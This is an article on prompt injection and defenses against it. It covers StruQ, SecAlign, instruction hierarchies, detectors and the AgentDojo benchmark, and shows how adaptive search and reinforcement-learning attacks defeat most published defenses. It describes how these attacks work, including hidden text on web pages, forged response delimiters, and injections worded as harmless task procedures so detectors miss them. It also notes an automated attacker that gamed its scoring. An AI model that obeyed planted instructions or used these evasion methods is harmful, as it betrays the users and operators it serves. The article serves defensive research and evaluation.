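# Adaptive attacks on prompt-injection defenses and what they show about learned goals

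## How prompt injection works and what trained defenses are meant to teach

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the model follows them instead of the instructions of the person it is working for. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications from 2023 to 2026. Developers now train models to ignore planted instructions. The trained models often do very well on published tests but much worse against attackers who adapt to the defense, and researchers disagree about what this gap shows about the rules and goals models learn in training.

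Suppose someone reading an article about kitchen knives asks their browser's assistant for a summary. The page's owner has added a line, in white type on a white background, telling any AI assistant to recommend a particular shop. The reader can't see the line, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the page and may well comply. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of attack on the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Hidden instructions on the page changed how the assistant behaved. Many assistants now also send email, move files and make payments, and a planted instruction can target any of those actions, which can be more harmful than a biased summary.

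### One stream of text

A language model takes its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the web page and the model's own earlier replies. Before the model processes it, software inserts marker tokens that label each stretch of text with a role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists the usual roles: system (the developer's standing instructions), user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output, which covers web pages and other outside content. A role also determines how much authority the text carries. System text outranks user text, and the model should use tool output as information but never follow it as instructions. The developer and the user are the model's principals, which means the model should act on their instructions but not on those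 of the knife page's owner.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem back to early pay phones, which signaled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the voice. A caller who played that tone into the handset could place calls for free. Phone companies fixed the flaw by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by passing the command and the user's data as separate arguments, so the database never reads the data as a command.

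A developer can keep the prompt and the web page apart in the same way until they reach the model. There, the role labels are just more tokens, so the two stay separate only to the extent that the model has been trained to separate them. The model also can't ignore everything phrased as an instruction, because a user may want it to translate a recipe, which consists of instructions. It has to decide which instructions to follow based on where they came from.

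### How it differs from jailbreaking

StruQ distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaks by the parties involved. A jailbreak involves two, the trusted company that provides the model and an untrusted user who tries to get the model to break the company's rules. Prompt injection adds a third party, who supplies the data and works against the provider and the user, both of whom are acting in good faith. StruQ gives the example of an employer that has a model score job applications, and an applicant who hides a line in the résumé telling the model to print the top score.

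An injected instruction can be harmless in itself, such as an instruction to print a number, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) tested simple handwritten injections on two widely used open models that had already gone through their makers' alignment training. The injections succeeded more than half the time.

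Some researchers also use the term "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user types the overriding instruction. Those cases are conflicts between the user and the developer, so they belong with jailbreaking when the question is whom the model serves.

### StruQ: rewarding the right answer

StruQ, short for structured queries, came out in February 2024 and has two parts. The first is a front end that takes the developer's prompt and the outside data separately and joins them with reserved delimiter tokens. It also repeatedly removes anything matching those delimiters from the data until none remain, so that an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The second part is a model fine-tuned on inputs in this format.

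The training items come from an ordinary instruction-tuning set, in which each item has an instruction, usually some data to apply it to, and a good response. Half of the items stay as they are, to preserve the model's general usefulness. For a quarter of them, the researchers append the instruction and data of another, randomly chosen item to the item's own data. For the remaining quarter, they do the same but first insert a fake response with imitation delimiters, so that the data looks like a finished exchange followed by a new request. Items with no data section stay unchanged. The target output is always the response to the original instruction.

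Fine-tuning then minimizes −log *p*(*y* | *x*), which makes the target response *y* more probable given the whole input *x*, injection included. StruQ puts every simulated attack at the end of the data and doesn't search for the wording that works best against the model. It therefore needs much less computation than adversarial training of image classifiers, which searches for worst-case inputs throughout training. After StruQ training, handwritten attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models succeeded on at most 2% of 208 test items, but attacks that a program optimized against the model succeeded far more often.

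### SecAlign: rewarding one answer over another

SecAlign, from an overlapping group of researchers, argues that training with that loss can make the right answer likelier while leaving the probability of the attacker's answer almost unchanged. An image classifier has a handful of possible outputs, so raising the probability of the right one lowers the probability of the wrong ones. A language model that writes *L* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* has *V*^*L* possible outputs, so the probability gained by the right answer can come almost entirely from outputs other than the attacker's.

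Each SecAlign training item consists of an input containing an injection, a desirable output, and an undesirable output. In the paper's example, the instruction asks for a Python function, the data describes the task of determining whether a number is prime, and an injected question at the end of the data asks whether dinosaurs exist. The desirable output is the code, and the undesirable output is a reply that dinosaurs are extinct. Both responses come from the instruction-tuning set, where they belong to the two items that the program spliced together, so no human has to label anything. The program always puts the injected text at the end of the data, as a plain addition 90% of the time and in the fake-response form 10% of the time.

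The training objective is direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for teaching a model to favor one response over another:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

*x* is the input containing the injection, *y_w* is the desirable response (the "winner") and *y_l* is the undesirable one (the "loser"). π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, assigns to response *y*. π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this training, so each fraction measures how much training has changed the probability of that response. The constant β, set at 0.1, controls how closely the model has to stay to the frozen copy. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value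 between 0 and 1.

At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, the bracket is zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training makes the winner ten times more likely and the loser ten times less likely, the bracket rises to about 0.46 and the loss falls to about 0.49. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and in practice the gap becomes very large. On one 7-billion-parameter model, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the attacker's answer to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300.

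*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) kept this objective and changed the data. It gave outside text its own message role, called "input". It also varied the position of the injection, because models trained only on attacks at the end had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own request. The injection is at the start of the data in 45% of items and at the end in another 45%, while the remaining 10% use the fake-response form, which has to come last. The undefended model wrote both responses, one to the clean input and one to the injected request alone, so that training would not also shift the model toward another model's style. About 19,000 such items were enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model in seven hours on eight GPUs.

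The method assumes that the software around the model has already identified which text is untrusted and assigned it the right role. It also assumes that an attacker can write anything within that role but cannot put text outside it.

### The instruction hierarchy

OpenAI's approach has more ranks and lets the model follow some lower-ranked instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. The model should follow aligned instructions, which fit with the instructions above them, but not misaligned ones, which oppose those instructions or have nothing to do with them. For example, if a developer has set up a car-sales assistant, the model should switch to Spanish when a user asks, but it should not become a gardening helper.

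The researchers create different training data for aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, a model writes a compound request, such as a request for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into parts. The researchers place the parts at different ranks and train toward the response that the whole request would have produced. For misaligned instructions, they train toward the answer the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction, or toward a refusal if no other answer is possible.

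The 2024 version treats planted text most strictly, counting every instruction in a search result or other tool output as misaligned. To build the examples, the researchers took existing records of a model browsing the web and had a second model write instructions into the search results. They trained the second model with reinforcement learning to confuse the first, so its attacks are worded for a specific target, unlike the instructions spliced in at random in StruQ and SecAlign. The defended model is then rewarded for giving the original answer, as though the added text were absent. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data but left out injections through tools other than browsing, to test whether the behavior would carry over. Robustness to those injections also improved.

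The current form of the method comes from Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI. It has four ranks (system, developer, user, tool) and an exact rule. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C_i* the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, counting from the top. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

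The model works down the ranks, keeping only the responses that satisfy each one, and skips any rank whose instructions would leave no responses. Read literally, this rule is more permissive than the 2024 policy, because the model would honor a request in a tool output as long as it conflicted with nothing ranked above it. We can't say that a trained model has the wrong goal without first settling which of these policies was intended.

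An IH-Challenge training item has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as to answer only "yes" or "no", an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that checks whether a response obeys the high-ranking instruction. During training, an attacking model fills the slot. It drafts a message, tests it on the current version of the defending model, and revises it based on the checker's result, up to a fixed number of tries. The defending model then answers the final message several times and is rewarded for the answers that pass, and the attacks become harder to resist as it improves.

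OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains that the training tasks vary so much because a model can earn reward by refusing everything that looks suspicious. One set of tasks therefore makes harmless requests look forbidden and counts a refusal as a failure. Training GPT-5 Mini this way raised its average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%.

OpenAI has since extended this approach by hardening GPT-5.6 with attacker models that improve through self-play, as described in *GPT-Red* (2026). Outside the company, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines the two lines of work, using a hierarchy of five ranks and a preference objective that penalizes some violations more heavily than others.

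### Detectors and defensive wording

Two kinds of defense avoid the expense of changing the model's weights. One is a detector, a separate classifier that looks for injections in the model's input or output. ProtectAI, Meta and Lakera all offer one. When a detector flags an injection, the system usually stops, so a user who asked for a summary doesn't get one. SecAlign aims instead for the model to keep doing the user's task as well as before, even with an injection in its input.

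The other kind consists only of words in the prompt. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes two typical examples. In one, the prompt puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow nothing else, and repeats the reminder after every tool output. The other labels the start and end of each piece of outside text. Wallace and colleagues compared their training with a system message that only stated the hierarchy, and training made the model much more robust than the message did. Products often combine all these layers, so when a detector stops an attack, the result doesn't show what the model behind it has learned.

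### AgentDojo, the usual test

Most of these defenses have a reported score on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents, meaning models that act through tools. It simulates four settings: an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Each task is paired with every goal in the same setting, which makes 629 test cases, and the current version has 949. In a typical case, the user asks how many appointments they have on a given day, and an attacker plants text where the agent will read it, asking it to send a security code to a stranger's address. Ordinary program code then checks the simulated mailbox and calendar to determine what happened. AgentDojo does not use a language model as judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge as well.

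AgentDojo reports three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task correctly despite the injection, with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal comes about. The Meta SecAlign paper gives all three for one 70-billion-parameter Llama model in three conditions, each with the added help of a prompt that repeats the user's request:

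| Llama 3.3 70B | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate (share of test cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trained defense | 59.8% | 43.4% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 84.5% | 79.5% | 1.9% |

On security alone the SecAlign model is perfect. It is also nearly useless, since an agent that does nothing cannot do the attacker's bidding either. (The jump in utility under Meta SecAlign is peculiar to this Llama model, and its cause is unclear. Other models lost a point or two.)

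Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, and warned that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any one specific attack. But researchers often run an attack that comes with it. The Meta SecAlign scores, for example, come from the built-in attack with the highest success rate on the public leaderboard. Used this way, AgentDojo is a fixed test, because the attack's wording does not change in response to the defense. It remains a standard benchmark, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on it.

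### What the training leaves open

Attack success rates measure only a model's outputs, and the training rewards only outputs. The SecAlign objective contains an input, two responses and their probabilities, but no term for who wrote which part of the input. In the item about prime numbers and dinosaurs, a model will prefer the code whether it has learned to ignore instructions in the data section, whichever instruction comes last, or any question unrelated to the main task. If every training item looks like this one, models that learn any of these rules reach the same loss. Better data can rule out a particular alternative rule, as the shuffled positions in Meta SecAlign did, but only if someone has thought of that rule beforehand.

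Wallace and colleagues concluded from their results on unfamiliar attacks that the model had "learned to internalize the instruction hierarchy". Ye and colleagues doubt it. They distinguish a model that recognizes a web page as a web page, and so ignores commands in it however an attacker phrases them, from a model that has memorized what attacks tend to look like. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) also suspect that models learn surface patterns. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, they found StruQ and SecAlign models that reject harmless text because of its position. Training rewards outputs, and a model that learned to ignore commands in web pages can get the same score on a fixed test as one that learned only the patterns, so the score alone doesn't show which of these a model learned.

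## Fixed tests, adaptive attacks and what a success rate measures

Meta SecAlign's attack success rate of 1.9% on AgentDojo was measured against a fixed attack. Someone planting text in a real web page can change the text, see whether it works, and try again, so a claim that a model is robust needs to specify whether it covers fixed attacks or adaptive ones.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

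Let *s* be a scenario, meaning a user's task paired with an attacker's goal, and let *a* be the text the attacker plants. *F*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the attacker's goal comes about. It is a probability because models usually choose their words partly at random. Average-case robustness concerns the expected failure over a fixed set of attacks, *A*₀:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{|A_0|}\sum_{a \in A_0} F(s,a)\right]$$

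Worst-case robustness concerns the failure under the best attack available in each scenario, where *A* contains every text that an allowed attacker could come up with:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\max_{a \in A} F(s,a)\right]$$

A lower average-case or worst-case success rate means a more robust model. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 attacks, one of which works in every scenario while the other 999 never work. The average-case rate is 0.1% and the worst-case rate is 100%. If the benchmark's makers had left out the one attack that works, the average would be zero, but the worst case would still be 100% because an attacker could still use it. As long as the benchmark contains only attacks that the attacker could also use, the average can't be higher than the worst case, but it can be any amount lower.

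The second formula adapts the concept of adversarial risk from *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018). Nobody can compute this risk exactly for a language model, because that would mean trying every possible text. Testers instead pick a particular attacker, which may be a program or a group of people, and measure how often the attacks it finds succeed. The measured rate is a lower bound on the true worst case, and Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the two the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. A low rate may mean that few working attacks exist, or that plenty exist and this attacker didn't find them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most testers can do to support a defense is to try hard to break it and fail.

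Attacks developed for a particular model can succeed far more often than existing ones. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes AgentDojo tests of an agent powered by the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the user tasks in the office setting, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

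### How image classifiers made adaptive testing the norm

Researchers ran into this problem years earlier while trying to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the classifier get them wrong. A typical rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The standard attack makes many small changes to the image, each following the gradient, the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

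Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them did well in earlier tests because they spoiled the gradient that standard attacks follow. Some added a processing step with no usable slope, for example, and others added randomness. Adversarial examples still existed, but the standard search could no longer find them. The researchers defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially by replacing the steps that blocked the gradient with smooth approximations and averaging over the randomness. They kept to the limits on the attacker that each defense's own paper had set.

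They defined an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is fully specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defense and is restricted only by the stated rules. They also listed signs that a test's attack is too weak. One is that the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, because any classifier must fail under those conditions if the attack is strong enough.

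Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time, using a search method that needs no gradient. For one defense, which cleaned up images before classifying them, accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 0%. Neither team overturned the results of adversarial training. A classifier trained that way kept about 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images. This is far from safe, but it shows that a defense's claims can hold up under adaptive testing.

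*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no new defenses were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then got around all thirteen recent defenses they examined, although almost all had been through such tests. A common mistake in those tests was to reuse an attack that had been adapted to an earlier defense. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones in the original papers, but no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A paper's statement that a defense was tested against adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence unless readers also know what the testers tried and how they fitted it to the defense.

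Nasr and colleagues found that most new defenses for language models were tested on reused collections of attack prompts, or with general-purpose attack programs given little compute. They judged this testing worse than that of defenses for image models a decade earlier. When they adapted their own attacks to each of 12 published defenses, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

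### The attacker's terms

The worst case depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, which security researchers define in a threat model. For prompt injection, the threat model starts with where the attacker can write. Meta SecAlign, for instance, has a separate message role for outside data, so a test that let the attacker write outside that role would violate its threat model.

The next item is the attacker's access to the model, which Nasr and colleagues divide into three levels. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients. One with access to output scores can send inputs and see the probability the model gives to each possible next token. One with access to outputs only sees just the finished text. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access. The owner of the knife page has far less access and may never see what the browser's assistant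 told its user, but could sign up for the same assistant and practice on it.

Knowing how a defense works is different from having access to the model. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how a system works, because designs tend to leak. Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing threat model should at least assume the attacker knows the model's architecture and training method and can send it queries.

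The remaining factors are the number of tries and the computing budget. Athalye and colleagues see no point in capping computation at a few thousand steps. They argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues add that requiring a lot of computation can be a real protection, as in cryptography, where breaking a cipher may take more computation than anyone has available. A defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours doesn't have that protection.

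### Four families of attack

Adaptive attacks on language models are all searches. The attacker tries a text, observes how the model reacts, and uses the result to choose the next one. Nasr and colleagues sort these attacks into four families. Gradient-based attacks use the model's weights to estimate which changes of wording would help. This works less well for text than for images, because text can only change in whole tokens, not by tiny amounts. In reinforcement learning, a second model proposes attacks and is trained to produce more of the kind that succeed. Search-based attacks keep a pool of candidate texts, vary them, and carry the better ones forward. In human red-teaming, people do the searching, guided by their own ideas about why the model behaved as it did.

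Human attackers still matter a great deal in prompt injection, unlike in attacks on image models, where simple programs easily beat them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, although attacks succeeded far more often on some models than on others.

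Different attackers find different weaknesses, so the measured success rate depends on how a tester combines their results. Suppose two attacks each succeed in half of the scenarios, but in opposite halves. Reporting the single best attack gives a success rate of 50%, while taking the best attack for each scenario gives 100%. Athalye and colleagues recommend the second method, which is closer to the worst-case formula. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), three leading language models attacked other models in 21 scenarios. Together, the three found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone.

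### What repetition does to a success rate

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

An attack that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and about 87% in 200. We therefore can't interpret an attack success rate without knowing whether it is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios with at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios, we also need to know how many attempts were made in each.

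Published comparisons sometimes mix single-attempt success rates with best-of-many rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of jailbreaks in which a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The study had used the most promising of 392 replies to each harmful request for the new method, but only a single reply for the established one. At 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods had a reported rate of 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

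The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, partly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. A failed attempt suggests that the scenario is hard and that the next attempt will probably fail too. CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times on five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, it would have risen to almost exactly 100%.

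If scenario *i* has its own success probability *pᵢ* per attempt, the expected share of scenarios broken within *k* attempts is 1 − 𝔼[(1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*]. For *k* above 1, this is lower than 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the average probability, unless all the *pᵢ* are equal. Suppose half the scenarios have a 2% chance of being broken per attempt and the other half can't be broken at all. The average is 1%, but 100 attempts break about 43% of the scenarios, compared with 63% if every scenario had a 1% chance, and no number of attempts will break more than half.

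So two attacks with the same average can have very different prospects. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared jailbreaks of GPT-4.1 mini on 159 harmful requests. On a single try, a model trained to write attacks did better than a program that altered letters at random. By 15 tries the random program had overtaken it, and at 1,000 tries it had succeeded on about 93% of the requests, against 75%. Feng and colleagues model the spread of the *pᵢ* with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, which for large *k* gives

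$$\text{share still unbroken after } k \text{ attempts} \approx C\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* and α depend on the shape of the spread. If α is 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts cuts the unbroken share to about 40% of what it was. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

This kind of curve, called a power law, falls much more slowly than the exponential decline that *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives for any single problem. Researchers don't agree that it fits well. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law in repeated jailbreak attempts, and attributes one reported departure at high numbers of attempts to the limited size of the datasets. Measuring at the number of attempts that matters is safer than extrapolating far beyond the data.

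Attempts also depend on each other because attackers learn. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, the attacking model saw how the defending model had responded and changed its approach, while the defending model started afresh each time. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Some of that increase comes from repetition, since 15 independent attempts at 1% each would give a 14% chance of at least one success, or less if the scenarios differ in difficulty. The top of the range is higher than that, which suggests that the attackers gained something from seeing the responses. Developers also often patch a model soon after someone reports a new attack, so an attempt next month may face a different system.

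### Why language models are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that researchers working on image classifiers had an easier problem than those working on language models. In the image research, the attacker could change pixels by a fixed amount, success meant a wrong label, and a program could search for the worst case by following the gradient. A decade of work still didn't solve the problem. With language models, the attacker can write anything, and there is often no agreed definition of success.

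For jailbreaks, success means that the model produced something harmful, and people disagree about what is harmful. Among the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues tested were some that broke no reasonable policy, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Testers often leave the verdict to another language model, which makes mistakes of its own. If the judge recognizes a share *t* of real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of failures as successes, then a true rate *r* shows up on average as

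$$r_{\text{measured}} = t\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so their measured rates are 46% and 60%, and one looks clearly safer than the other.

Success is easier to measure for prompt injection, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker's goal is often a definite action that a program can check for, as in AgentDojo. But realistic settings with tools and files take a lot of work to build, so there are few of them. Also, averaging over the attacker goals in one benchmark gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand.

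Searching for a successful attack is still difficult. An agent may call several tools before it acts, and a tester who can't see the steps in between has little information for revising an attack. Commercial systems combine a model with filters and other safeguards, and change without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a result. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues concluded that newer models had become harder to attack on average, but that worst-case security had barely improved. They also warned that tests were too weak to track progress properly. The adaptive tests that followed are a better guide to the current state of security.

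### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

The main objection to worst-case testing is that no real attacker has unlimited time, skill and computing power. The owner of the knife page, for example, would not rent a GPU cluster to promote a shop. Demanding protection against every possible attack also has drawbacks. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) points out that classifiers trained against worst-case changes do less well on ordinary images, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes such training as overly conservative. Both propose that a model should withstand most changes to its input instead of all of them.

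That is a sensible standard for disturbances that happen by chance, like noise in a photograph, but it is less reassuring when someone chooses the disturbance. If a model resists 99.9% of possible wordings, an attacker will look for the remaining 0.1%, so the model's security depends on how hard those wordings are to find.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defense works, not how much it costs to break. If an attack fails only because the tester ran out of money, the result measures the tester's budget. Another attacker may have more money, or may not need it, since a successful attack can be copied. The attacks that CAISI's red-teamers developed for AgentDojo's office setting also worked in the other three settings. In the later competition, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones.

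I would not conclude from this that cost is irrelevant.

A product operator has good reason to prefer a defense that fails after a thousand attempts to one that fails after three. Nasr and colleagues accept that even a detector they can defeat is useful against unsophisticated attackers. Success rates at several numbers of attempts, with the attacker's access stated, would be more useful to the operator than a verdict of "broken".

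The effort an attack takes is also evidence about what a model has learned. A model that had really learned to ignore commands in web pages might still fail on a few strange inputs found only by a long search, but it shouldn't fail just because someone reworded a command.

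## How published defenses fared against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, covers twelve defenses. The original papers for most of them reported attack success rates near zero. Three defenses (StruQ, Meta SecAlign and Circuit Breakers) retrain the model, three, including RPO, add wording to the prompt, four are detectors, and two depend on a check whose details the attacker should not know. Circuit Breakers and RPO target jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injection.

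The team tested eight of the defenses on the same 80 AgentDojo cases from the office, Slack and travel settings, leaving out the banking setting, which it considered less realistic. A search program planted a text and recorded the agent's response. One language model then wrote new versions, while another scored from 1 to 10 how close each came to the attacker's goal. The program could query the defended system up to 800 times per case, but it usually made little progress after the first 100 to 200 queries.

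The researchers tested the other four defenses against an attacking model that improved through reinforcement learning. This model had no safety training, and the researchers gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defense it was attacking. It had five tries per session, with feedback after each, and 32 sessions per case.

### Trained defenses

StruQ's developers tested whether planted text could get the model to print a fixed phrase instead of answering the user, and handwritten attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues followed the same setup, their attacking model succeeded in every case they tried. Most of its attempts imitated system-level instructions. StruQ's front end deletes forged delimiters from the data, so the imitation presumably worked through its wording rather than through the markers that separate the roles.

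Automated attackers can also mislead the people running them. In one version of the StruQ test, the score only approximated success, and the attacking model learned to raise it without defeating the defense. The researchers therefore recommend reading the attacks as well as counting them.

Attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded about 2% of the time in its own paper, but the search attack succeeded in 96% of cases. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 35% of the 80 cases against the undefended Llama model and in 5% against Meta SecAlign. The search attack succeeded in every case against the undefended model. Its successful attacks took a median of 14 queries against that model and 37 against Meta SecAlign, so the training did make working attacks harder to find, though not by much. The setting was also new to Meta SecAlign, since its training attacks followed templates and did not involve tool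 use.

Circuit Breakers failed in 100% of cases on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. HarmBench tests jailbreaks, so the result is evidence about how well training against attacks generalizes, not about whether a model can distinguish a user's instructions from text on a web page. Nasr and colleagues compare all three failures to those of earlier image classifiers, where training on attacks collected beforehand gave little protection.

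### Detectors, hidden checks and prompt wording

The table gives the remaining AgentDojo results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only, since they are easiest to compare on a single model. Both attack columns show the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal. For the search attack, a case counts if the attacker succeeded at least once within 800 queries.

| Defense added to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Benign utility | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
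|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (prompt wording) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching (prompt wording) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

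PromptGuard, PIGuard and the Protect AI detector are small language models fine-tuned on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. For each text, the search program received the detector's confidence score and whether it had flagged the text. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its advantage if it were tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

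PromptGuard, by contrast, barely reduced utility but stopped almost no attacks. Even the fixed attack succeeded nearly as often with it as without it. In this table, only PIGuard and MELON blocked the fixed attack every time, so most of these defenses already let some attacks through on Gemini before anyone adapted an attack to them.

Many of the successful injections were hard for detectors to catch because they contained no obvious threat or open attempt to override the user. They read like a harmless requirement of the user's task, such as a procedure to complete first. Real documents and calendar entries also contain procedures and requests, so a detector that flagged all such text would block much legitimate work.

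MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary. It raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again, since those calls probably came from the planted text. On a Llama model, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about how MELON works and in 95% with the full details, so keeping the design secret helped somewhat but didn't stop most attacks.

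Data Sentinel also relies on a secret. It asks a separate model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the incoming text, and if the model fails, it flags the text as containing commands. Its makers trained that model against a simulated adaptive attacker and reported almost no missed attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker evaded detection in every case. It also got the main model to perform the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

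The two prompt defenses in the table use techniques from the first section. Spotlighting marks off the outside text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Their best result on the fixed test was an attack success rate of 1%, achieved by adding spotlighting to Meta SecAlign. This improved on Meta SecAlign alone, but the search attack raised the rate to 99%. It needed a median of 37 queries with or without spotlighting, so the extra wording added no measurable work for the attacker.

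### What people found that programs did not

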